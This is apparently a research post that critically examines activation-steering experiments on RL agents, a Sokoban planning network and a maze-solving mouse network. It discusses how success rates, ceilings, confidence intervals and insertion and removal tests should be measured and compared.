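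Hand-made levels make such steering easier in several ways. In the agent-path levels of Bush and colleagues, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent only has to walk there, so it isn't pushing a box when it chooses its route. On ordinary levels, the agent's own planned path hardly matters while it is pushing a box, and these steps lower the average. They can't account for the whole gap, though. If the edit worked on 90% of walking steps and on no pushing steps, an average of 7.1% would mean that the agent walked freely on only 8% of its steps. It surely walks more than that, because it has to get behind a box again each time it changes the direction of the push.

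The long route in a hand-made level also adds only some moves, whereas the direction requested on a hard level may lead away from every solution. The hard levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez and colleagues sorted by difficulty. Its harder sets contain levels that earlier networks of the same kind had failed to solve. So neither group tested its path edits on a typical sample of levels.

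The controls in the Bush study support the same conclusion. Even random vectors sent the agent along the long route about 30% of the time, roughly four times the success rate of the trained agent-direction vectors on hard levels. Either the agent's choice in the two-route levels is easy to change, or editing so many squares is unusually disruptive, or both.

The number of edited squares is the other plausible explanation for the gap. An edit to one square leaves the old plan in place on all the others, whereas an edit along the whole short route leaves less of the old plan to conflict with it. The levels and the number of squares together probably explain most of the gap, but the published results don't show how much is due to each.

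### An experiment to separate the explanations

The two groups' levels are compatible, because both have a playable area of 8×8 squares. A researcher could give the 200 two-route levels to the network of Taufeeque and colleagues and compare edits to one square with edits to a whole route, on both kinds of level. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of success:

| Main reason for the gap | Two-route levels, one square | Two-route levels, whole route | Hard levels, one square | Hard levels, whole route |
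|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of level | High | High | Low | Low |
| Number of squares edited | Low | High | Low | High |
| Both are necessary | Low | High | Low | Low |

The same runs can measure success by both the next action at the fork and the outcome of the episode. Starting some edits on the first move and others ten moves later would test the effect of timing. A network that has already formed a plan may be harder to redirect, because its strongest path suppresses the alternatives. Repeating all the tests in the network of Bush and colleagues would show whether the choice of network affects the results.

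"Hand-made" and "hard" are crude categories, and how much worse the alternative move is may matter more. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. The same program could determine whether each requested move leaves the level solvable and how many extra moves it adds. If edits work on hard levels whenever the alternative adds only a few moves, the results no longer contradict each other. The path information would then steer the agent when its options are nearly equal and fail to when one option is much better. This claim is narrower than "the path representation controls the agent" but more useful for predicting behaviour.

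### Counting any of three directions

Taufeeque and colleagues also score their 2024 edits more generously. They try all three alternative directions for each case and count a success if at least one works without causing a simple deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall away from its target. This "best-case" score is 82.5% for box directions, up from 49.3%, and 20.7% for agent directions, up from 7.1%.

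They introduced the score because the edits seemed to change a box's movement only when the new move didn't lead to such a deadlock. The concern is sensible because a network can use plans without following one that leads to a deadlock. An average over all directions may therefore understate how much the network relies on the edited information. If the explanation is right, it slightly supports the claim that these activations hold a plan, because it suggests that the network evaluates the edited plan against the board.

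But three attempts will succeed at least once more often than a single attempt, whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt works independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The averages come from 24,000 data points and the best-case scores from 8,000, which fits three attempts per case. The published scores are close to what this formula predicts from the averages:

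| Label | Average (%) | Best case (%) | Three independent attempts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Box direction | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent direction | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The rise from the average to the best case doesn't support the deadlock explanation, but it doesn't count against it either, because deadlocks could produce similar numbers. The explanation is weak for agent directions anyway, because an agent walking across an empty floor can't trap a box.

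Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that single-square edits could also fail because they leave contradictions that make the network malfunction. A researcher could test this by writing a complete, consistent plan that ends in a deadlock into the network. If the agent still doesn't follow the plan, the network is probably rejecting bad plans. If it does, the earlier failures probably came from the contradictions.

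A fairer score would use a fixed rule to exclude deadlocking moves before any edits, then average over the remaining moves. Suppose one of three alternatives causes a deadlock and the edit works for one of the other two. The ordinary average is 33%, the best-case score is 100%, and the average over safe moves is 50%. Only the last figure accounts for deadlocks without rewarding extra attempts. Reporting the success rate on deadlocking moves separately would test the deadlock explanation directly.

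The scores in the 2025 path-channel study also count any alternative action as a success. If the attempts were independent, the 53.2% for agent-movement channels would correspond to about 22% for a direction chosen in advance. The 53.2% is therefore not comparable with the 7.1% average, or with the rate at which Bush and colleagues sent their agent along a specific route.

### Two hundred levels from 25 designs

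Each set of 200 levels in the Bush study consists of 25 designs in eight orientations, and an edit that works on a design in one orientation will probably work in most of the others. However, a convolutional network's filters have a fixed orientation, so it may respond differently to a rotated board. The effective number of independent levels is therefore between 25 and 200.

If ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same design, the effective number is roughly

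200 / (1 + 7ρ).

At a success rate of 90%, the 95% confidence interval depends on ρ as follows:

| Correlation between copies | Effective number of levels | 95% interval (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 85 to 93 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 78 to 96 |
| 1 | 25 | 73 to 97 |

Even the widest interval is far above 7.1%, so the number of designs doesn't explain the disagreement between the two groups. The number of designs matters more for small differences within the Bush study. The agent-path edits succeeded in 94.6% of levels at layer 1 and 90.1% at layer 2, a gap of nine levels out of 200. A single design and its copies make up eight levels, so one design could account for most of that gap.

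To get a realistic confidence interval, the researcher can draw 25 designs at random with replacement, keep all eight copies of each, calculate the success rate and repeat the process many times. Results for each design would also help, because a 90% overall success rate could mean that the edit fails completely on two or three designs, or that it fails in about one orientation of nearly every design. In the first case, the researcher should look for what those few layouts have in common. In the second, the network may represent some directions less well than others.

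Reusing designs can also be an advantage. In another test, Bush and colleagues built the same few designs with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and let the agent wait before its first move. The number of waiting steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels rose from zero for the shortest corridors to three for the longest. Because the designs were the same at every length, other differences in layout can't explain the trend.

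Overlap between cases also affects the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. They report a margin of ±0.3 points for the 7.1% figure, about what 24,000 independent cases would produce. But the hard set has only about 3,400 levels, so many cases must come from the same level. With 3,400 independent cases, the margin would be about ±0.9 points, which is still small. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds on other kinds of level.

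### Predictions before results

A researcher who states a prediction before running the experiment can't adjust it to fit the outcome. In 2023 the maze group tried a version of this by asking readers to predict its findings before publication, with probabilities for many of the answers. The questions covered what would draw the mouse to the cheese, how many goals the network had, and how few activations someone would have to edit to send the mouse to a range of places.

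One reader who answered such a survey expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter and distance through the maze not to. The published analysis found that both mattered, so the reader was half wrong. But the reader had predicted the odd result, the effect of straight-line distance, which makes it less surprising than it looks. The reader also gave a 10% chance to the network having a single goal, 40% to several goals that depend on context, and 50% to something stranger.

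The same reader gave a 75% chance that no edit changing 10% or less of the activations would easily steer the mouse to a range of destinations in at least three quarters of mazes. The published edit changed one activation, but it worked much better for some destinations than for others. Whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as "easily" and "a range". A prediction needs a scoring rule that defines such terms in advance.

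The survey also had a basic limit, because the researchers already had results when they wrote the questions. The reader had discussed some of them with the team. Asking outsiders to predict known results measures how surprising those results are, but it doesn't stop researchers from choosing which mazes, strengths or outcomes to report. To prevent that, researchers have to settle on their own procedure in advance, as Liu and Chen did in their study of colliding discs.

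### Separate levels for tuning and testing

Tuning the strength of an edit is reasonable if the final test uses levels that weren't used for tuning and the control gets the same tuning, as in the study by Poupart and colleagues. It is easy to forget to tune the control. If a researcher tries twenty strengths for the intended edit and only one for the control, the intended edit has more chances to look good.

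The researchers found the constants that redirected the Heist agent by trying a range of values in each layer, and they say it is hard to know in advance which value will lead to which object. The best value from such a sweep will tend to look better than it is, especially when the effect is weak. For example, one constant in an early layer sent the agent to the gem in 12.2% of runs. The 94% success rate for the green key can't be a fluke of this kind if it comes from a reasonable number of runs. Choosing each constant on half of the mazes and reporting its success on the other half would remove the doubt about the weaker results.

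Researchers should choose test mazes using random seeds or a simple rule such as "the first 100". They should report results for each type of level alongside the overall average, as Mini and colleagues do when they break retargeting down by maze size and distance from the mouse's usual path. For Sokoban, it would be useful to add the 1,000 unfiltered Boxoban test levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solves 99.3% of these, and they are closer to the levels it trained on than either the hard levels or the two-route ones.

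### Repeating the experiment on other trained networks

Testing one network on thousands of mazes can't show whether a result holds for other networks. Two networks with the same design and training data can still differ, because training starts from random weights and involves random choices throughout. Allchin's five agents, for example, responded very differently to the same kind of edit.

Most of the Heist results come from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one point in training. The researchers found the same broad pattern of negative activations around objects still to be collected in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed. Checkpoints from one run also share a training history, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among networks trained separately.

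In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks with different random seeds and labelled their channels automatically. A channel counted as a path channel if its activations predicted future box or agent movements with an AUC above 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen square where the movement happens has a higher activation than one where it doesn't.) They found 28 to 36 such channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. The new networks also had similar weights for extending a path from square to square, and most had the same pattern of competition between directions.

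On the original network, the automatic labels matched the researchers' labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Four networks are also a small sample. If all four share a feature, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of such networks that have it runs from about 40% to 100%.

This check covered the structure of the networks but not the effects of editing them. The success rates for editing path channels come only from the original network. The channels in the other four networks are already labelled, so a researcher could run the same edits in those networks and report all five success rates and their spread.

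## Partial and full retargeting

An edit that brings the mouse to a chosen square in 40% of mazes may have achieved little, because the mouse might visit that square in 35% of mazes without the edit. But 40% may also be a good result, because the mouse might reach real cheese there in only 42% of mazes.

Retargeting is *full* if the edit works as well as moving the real goal to the chosen place, and *partial* if it works less well but still has an effect. The *ceiling* is how often the unedited agent reaches the place when the real goal is there. The *floor* is the base rate, or how often the unedited agent reaches the place when the goal is not there. A simple score puts the edit on a scale between the two:

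score = (edited − base) / (ceiling − base)

An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that works as well as the real goal scores 1. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| Target square | Base (%) | Edited (%) | Ceiling (%) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On the way to the top-right corner | 85 | 88 | 95 | 0.30 |
| In a side corridor | 10 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| In a distant corner | 2 | 14 | 16 | 0.86 |

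The edit with the highest arrival rate has the lowest score because the mouse was already going that way. Another edit succeeds in only 14% of mazes but is close to full retargeting, since real cheese in the distant corner would hardly attract the mouse either.

This matters for the real maze network. A reader of the 2023 blog post asked how often the mouse reaches cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners of the largest mazes, and how often an edit can send it there. One of the researchers from Mini and colleagues guessed, without running any statistics, that edits succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but gave no figure for real cheese. The post on the network's direction channels, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, gives a partial answer. The unedited mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner of 15×15 mazes 40%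 of the time. The post used that size because the success rate in 25×25 mazes was extremely low. An edit that reaches the bottom right of a large maze 14% of the time may therefore work nearly as well as placing real cheese there.

An edit can exceed the ceiling and score above 1. Zeroing the channel for "up", as described earlier, raised the success rate in these mazes to 52%. If the base rate were 5% (an invented figure), that edit would score (52 − 5)/(40 − 5) ≈ 1.3. A score well above 1 suggests that the edit does something besides moving the goal.

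The score is unreliable where the ceiling and base rates are nearly equal. Both are close to 100% on the mouse's usual route, and both may be close to zero in the far corners of large mazes. To keep such squares from dominating the result, a researcher can sum (edited − base) over all squares and divide by the sum of (ceiling − base). Even in the side corridor, estimating the score takes a fair amount of data. If each of the three rates came from 100 separate mazes, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.60 would run from about 0.37 to 0.83.

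### Editing one activation or eleven

Mini and colleagues took the first 100 mazes, removed the cheese, and tried to send the mouse to every free square in turn. One edit changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting the cell of channel 55 nearest the target square to +5.5. They had tuned this strength on one maze, and it is about nine times the value of roughly 0.6 that the channel normally reaches at the cheese. Another edit set one cell to +1.0 in each of the eleven cheese channels, which they had found by eye. They compared the edits with a floor, the unedited network in the maze without cheese, and a ceiling, real cheese placed on the target square.

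Removing the original cheese makes the comparison fair because the mouse never has two cheese signals to choose between. It also makes the task easier than the one the reader asked about, which was redirecting a mouse that can still see cheese elsewhere.

The measure of success was the *normalized path probability*. Every maze is free of loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start *s*₀ to a target *s*ₜ. If the path takes *t* steps and needs action *a*ᵢ on square *s*ᵢ, then

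P = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) · π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) · … · π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁)]^(1/*t*).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps. Taking the *t*-th root stops long paths from scoring worse merely because they are long.

On 13×13 mazes, the average over all free squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either. The paper shows the floor and ceiling results as heatmaps without giving their averages, so we can't calculate the score, which could vary a lot depending on those averages. With an invented ceiling of 0.75 and floor of 0.55, the two edits would score 0.49 and 0.73. Raising the floor to 0.62 would lower the scores to 0.21 and 0.58.

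### From step probabilities to arrivals

The value 0.647 is an average probability per step, not the probability that the mouse reaches its destination. If the mouse takes the correct step with probability 0.647 on each of 20 squares, the probability that it follows the exact path is 0.647²⁰ ≈ 0.02%. At 0.695 it is about 0.07%, so increasing the average per-step probability by 0.048 makes a perfect run about four times as likely.

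These figures assume the same probability on every square of every path. Suppose instead that half the targets have a value of 0.95 and the other half 0.344. The average is still 0.647, but the average probability of a perfect 20-step run is about 18%. The published averages therefore don't determine how often the mouse makes a perfect run.

A perfect run is also a stricter test than we need. A mouse that bumps into a wall, or enters a side corridor and comes back, can still reach the target. Three invented mice on a 20-step path show how far the measures can disagree:

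| Behaviour | Normalized path probability | Perfect run (%) | Arrives eventually (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Takes the correct step with probability 0.647, otherwise stays put | 0.647 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Takes the correct step with probability 0.695, otherwise stays put | 0.695 | 0.07 | 100 |
| Takes the correct step with probability 0.95 on 19 squares, but leaves for the corner 99% of the time at one fork | 0.757 | 0.4 | 1 |

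The mouse with the highest normalized path probability almost never arrives, while the slow mouse in the first row always does, after an average of 31 moves. The geometric mean averages a low probability at one fork over all 20 steps, even though a wrong turn there decides the whole episode. This could plausibly happen in real mazes, which have many corridor squares and few forks.

The arrival rate avoids the problem, but measuring it requires complete episodes and a limit on their length. If the limit is too long, even a wandering mouse will visit most of a small maze. The arrival rate also counts a mouse that only passes through the target on its way to the corner, so the base rate has to be subtracted.

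Mini and colleagues also report the ratio of the edited probability to the base probability. The ratio shows whether an edit helps at all, but it can make a negligible effect look large. Raising the normalized path probability from 0.02 to 0.10 gives a ratio of 5, yet the mouse still has only a 10% chance of taking a typical correct step.

### Distance and maze size

The edits work best near the path from the mouse's start to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this with a third edit, which sets one cell to +2.3 in each of seven channels that they call "effective". The average normalized path probability was about 0.9 for targets on the path. It fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from the path and levelled off for the most distant ones at around 0.2, which is also what a mouse would score by choosing evenly among its five actions.

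The levelling-off may arise because the unedited mouse heads for the top right from most squares, so it tends to turn round on a side branch. Suppose the edited mouse takes the correct step with probability 0.9 along the usual path and 0.2 on a branch. A target ten steps along the path and 25 steps down a branch would then have a value of 0.31. With 50 steps down the branch, the value would be 0.26, because the branch makes up most of the route and the value can't fall below 0.2. These invented probabilities roughly reproduce the shape of the measured curve without assuming that the signal weakens with distance.

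The ratio to the base probability peaked at about 5 for targets near the path and stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped on average even where the mouse was unlikely to arrive. But the normalized path probability can't exceed 1, so only a target with a base probability of 0.2 or less can reach a ratio of 5. A few squares with very low base probabilities could account for much of the peak.

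Success also fell as the mazes got larger. Larger mazes contain more squares far from the usual path, so distance may explain some or all of the drop. Comparing targets at the same distance from that path in mazes of different sizes would separate the two effects.

Individual mazes can give the wrong impression. The blog post shows the edit in three randomly generated mazes that the researchers had not hand-picked. The edit could not steer the mouse at all in one of them, and steering seemed easier in the largest, although on average it is harder in larger mazes. The researchers later took the cells that had redirected the mouse in one maze and edited the same cells in other mazes of the same size. In some of these, the mouse's most likely path did not change.

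### Does the shortfall reveal missing circuits?

Mini and colleagues reason that if all of the network's cheese-seeking depended on the eleven channels, editing them would probably redirect the mouse as effectively as moving the cheese does. It doesn't, so they infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the edit accurately reproduces real cheese's effect on those channels.

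The edit only crudely copies the activations that cheese produces. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect a 10×10 block of cells in each of this layer's 128 channels, or up to 12,800 activations, while the larger of the two main edits changes eleven. Later layers may respond to the shape of the natural patch and not only to the cell with the highest activation. If so, the edit would not fully reproduce the effect of cheese even if no other channel mattered.

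In one variation, the researchers set channel 55 to +5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else, and the mouse followed the target about as well as before. The irregular negative values elsewhere in the channel therefore don't explain why the simple edit falls short. But this variation still raises only one cell, so it doesn't test whether the shape of the positive patch matters.

On the coarse grid, a raised cell may not identify an exact square, but it can't cover two separate corridors. The grid has 16 cells for 25 squares in each direction, so one cell can cover a 2×2 block of squares. According to *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the maze generator always leaves squares with two even coordinates open and always puts walls on squares with two odd ones. Every 2×2 block contains one square of each kind, and any other open square in the block is next to the one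 that is always open, so the open squares in a block are always connected.

Mini and colleagues tried larger values in channel 55 alone, and these still did worse than editing all the cheese channels, so the strength of the single-channel edit probably doesn't explain the difference. The overall size of the edit doesn't explain it either. The edit to eleven channels worked better even though its vector length was smaller, at √11 × 1.0 ≈ 3.3 compared with 5.5 for the edit to channel 55.

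A gap remains between the eleven-channel edit and real cheese. The edit gave all eleven channels the same +1.0, although nothing suggests that cheese raises them equally, and the best values may differ between parts of the maze. A researcher could fit a separate strength for each channel on one set of mazes and test the result on another. Poupart and colleagues also chose which layers to edit before fitting anything.

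Other observations make it plausible that more channels are involved. In the comments on the blog post, a researcher from the Mini et al. team describes the channels as gates to slightly different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. If the signal is this spread out among the channels that the team recognised by eye, some of it may well be in channels that are harder to identify by inspection.

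Even so, additional channels don't necessarily imply additional mechanisms. The later layers might have a single cheese-seeking circuit that reads thirty channels, of which the group found eleven. Either that or several circuits with separate inputs could explain the shortfall.

### Inserting and removing the natural pattern

A cleaner test is possible because everything the later layers receive about the cheese passes through the layer with the eleven channels. For each position of the mouse, a researcher can run the network on the same maze twice, once with cheese on the target square and once with no cheese. Copying all 128 channels from the run with cheese into the run without it must reproduce the effect of real cheese exactly. An edit at this layer can therefore reach the ceiling, and the open question is how many channels it needs to change.

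In an *insertion* test, the researcher copies only the eleven cheese channels into the run without cheese. This replaces the single raised cells with the complete natural pattern at its natural strength, so it removes both of the rival explanations at once. A *removal* test goes the other way, copying the cheese-free values of the eleven channels into a run with real cheese. Together, the tests have four possible outcomes:

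| Insertion | Removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the ceiling | Cheese-seeking disappears | The eleven channels carry all the cheese information that the policy uses |
| Reaches the ceiling | Cheese-seeking remains | The eleven are sufficient, but other channels can replace them |
| Falls short | Cheese-seeking disappears | The eleven are necessary but work together with other channels |
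| Falls short | Cheese-seeking remains | Other channels carry a cheese signal of their own |

Only the first row would contradict the claim that other channels carry cheese information that affects the mouse's behavior. In the second row, the claim would be true, but the shortfall would be poor evidence for it, because a better edit of the same channels would have eliminated the shortfall.

The published swaps between mazes were not quite insertion tests, because they also brought in traces of other walls and left information about the original cheese in the remaining channels. The cheese vector makes a removal test easy. Subtracting it from the whole layer lowered the median probability of choosing the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. A researcher could subtract only the part of the vector in the eleven channels. If the median again fell to about 0.03, little cheese-seeking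 would be left to attribute to other channels. If it fell only to 0.5, say, most of the signal would be in other channels.

Setting the channels to zero would be a worse way to remove them, because zero can be outside a channel's normal range. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* notes that one important channel in the network's last convolutional layer ranges from about 20 to 55.

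If insertion falls short of the ceiling, the researcher can add more channels, starting with those that cheese affects most, until the edit reaches it. Until someone tries this, further cheese channels are the most likely explanation for at least part of the shortfall, but how much they explain is unknown.

### Plans that re-form after an edit

The maze researchers repeat their edit at every step, which is a fair imitation of real cheese, since the cheese also appears in every image the agent sees. The Sokoban agent has a memory, so a researcher can stop editing and see whether the agent keeps the new plan.

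Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the agent generally went back to a better plan once they stopped imposing a worse one, perhaps because the squares they hadn't edited still held information that contradicted the worse plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study of path channels explains how a plan can re-form after an edit. In their account, the network adds activation beside the boxes and targets with each new observation. Other weights then extend this activation square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two paths meet. On one 20×20 level, the paths reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within four moves. Paths of that length could rebuild many of the routes on an ordinary 8×8 board, so an edit that stops after one move leaves the network ample time to restore the old route.

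The network also prunes plans that run into obstacles. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and weaken it until an alternative can take over. To test this, the researchers made the negative activations near a wall positive on one level, and the network planned a route through the wall. They then repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. The edit kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer moves. The same process therefore works against an imposed plan that hits an obstacle.

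Copies of the old plan are another obstacle. The box-movement channels are spread over three layers, with separate channels for near and distant moves. Only the channels for near moves compete with one another, so rewriting a near move can leave a distant one unchanged. An edit's effect also depends on which part of the memory it changes. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move reduced the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state, the layer's output, left the agent unable to solve any level. Editing only the cell state of this network would probably have less lasting influence than editing the hidden state.

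The 2025 study proposes that the agent tends to follow whichever plan first connects a box to a target. This is simpler than supposing that the agent compares the imposed plan with a better one and rejects it, and the 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value without finding one. The 2025 account also explains why the network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one in the experiment described earlier. On this account, the agent usually returns to a better plan because better plans are usually shorter and connect sooner. If so, an imposed detour should last when the researcher writes all of it, on every square and in all the relevant channels, and fade when the researcher writes only its first step.

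To test this, a researcher could stop the edit after a set number of moves and record how many runs are still on the new route one, five and ten moves later. This test needs its own ceiling, because even a real change may have no lasting effect once it is undone. The researcher could measure that ceiling by blocking the old route with a real wall, removing the wall after the same number of moves, and counting how often the agent goes back. If it goes back just as often after a real wall as after an edit, the fading reflects how readily the agent replans more than it reflects the quality of the edit.

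### Why a score of 0.6 is not 60% of a goal

A partial score is evidence that the later layers can turn the edited activations into movement towards a place, if control edits of the same kind fail. It doesn't measure what share of the goal those activations contain. Suppose two channels both carry the cheese's position and the mouse follows whichever is stronger. Editing either one redirects the mouse completely, so each scores 1 and the two shares would add up to 200%. If the mouse moves only when both channels agree, each scores 0 when edited alone, although together they control it fully.

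An average of 0.6 can also come from different patterns of control. The edit may work perfectly in 60% of mazes and fail in the rest, or it may have a moderate effect in all of them. In the first case, researchers can predict when the edit will work if they find out what the successful mazes have in common. The distance results suggest that the maze network is closer to this case, since the mouse follows the edit well near its usual path and poorly down long side branches. The edit may be weak on those branches, or the mouse may rarely go down them even for real cheese. The missing averages for real cheese on the same squares would help distinguish these explanations, so reporting them would be more useful than reporting 0.695 more precisely.

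Reaching the ceiling would still not show that the edited activations represent a goal, since repeated edits to the Sokoban agent's next-action channels could probably reach the ceiling too.
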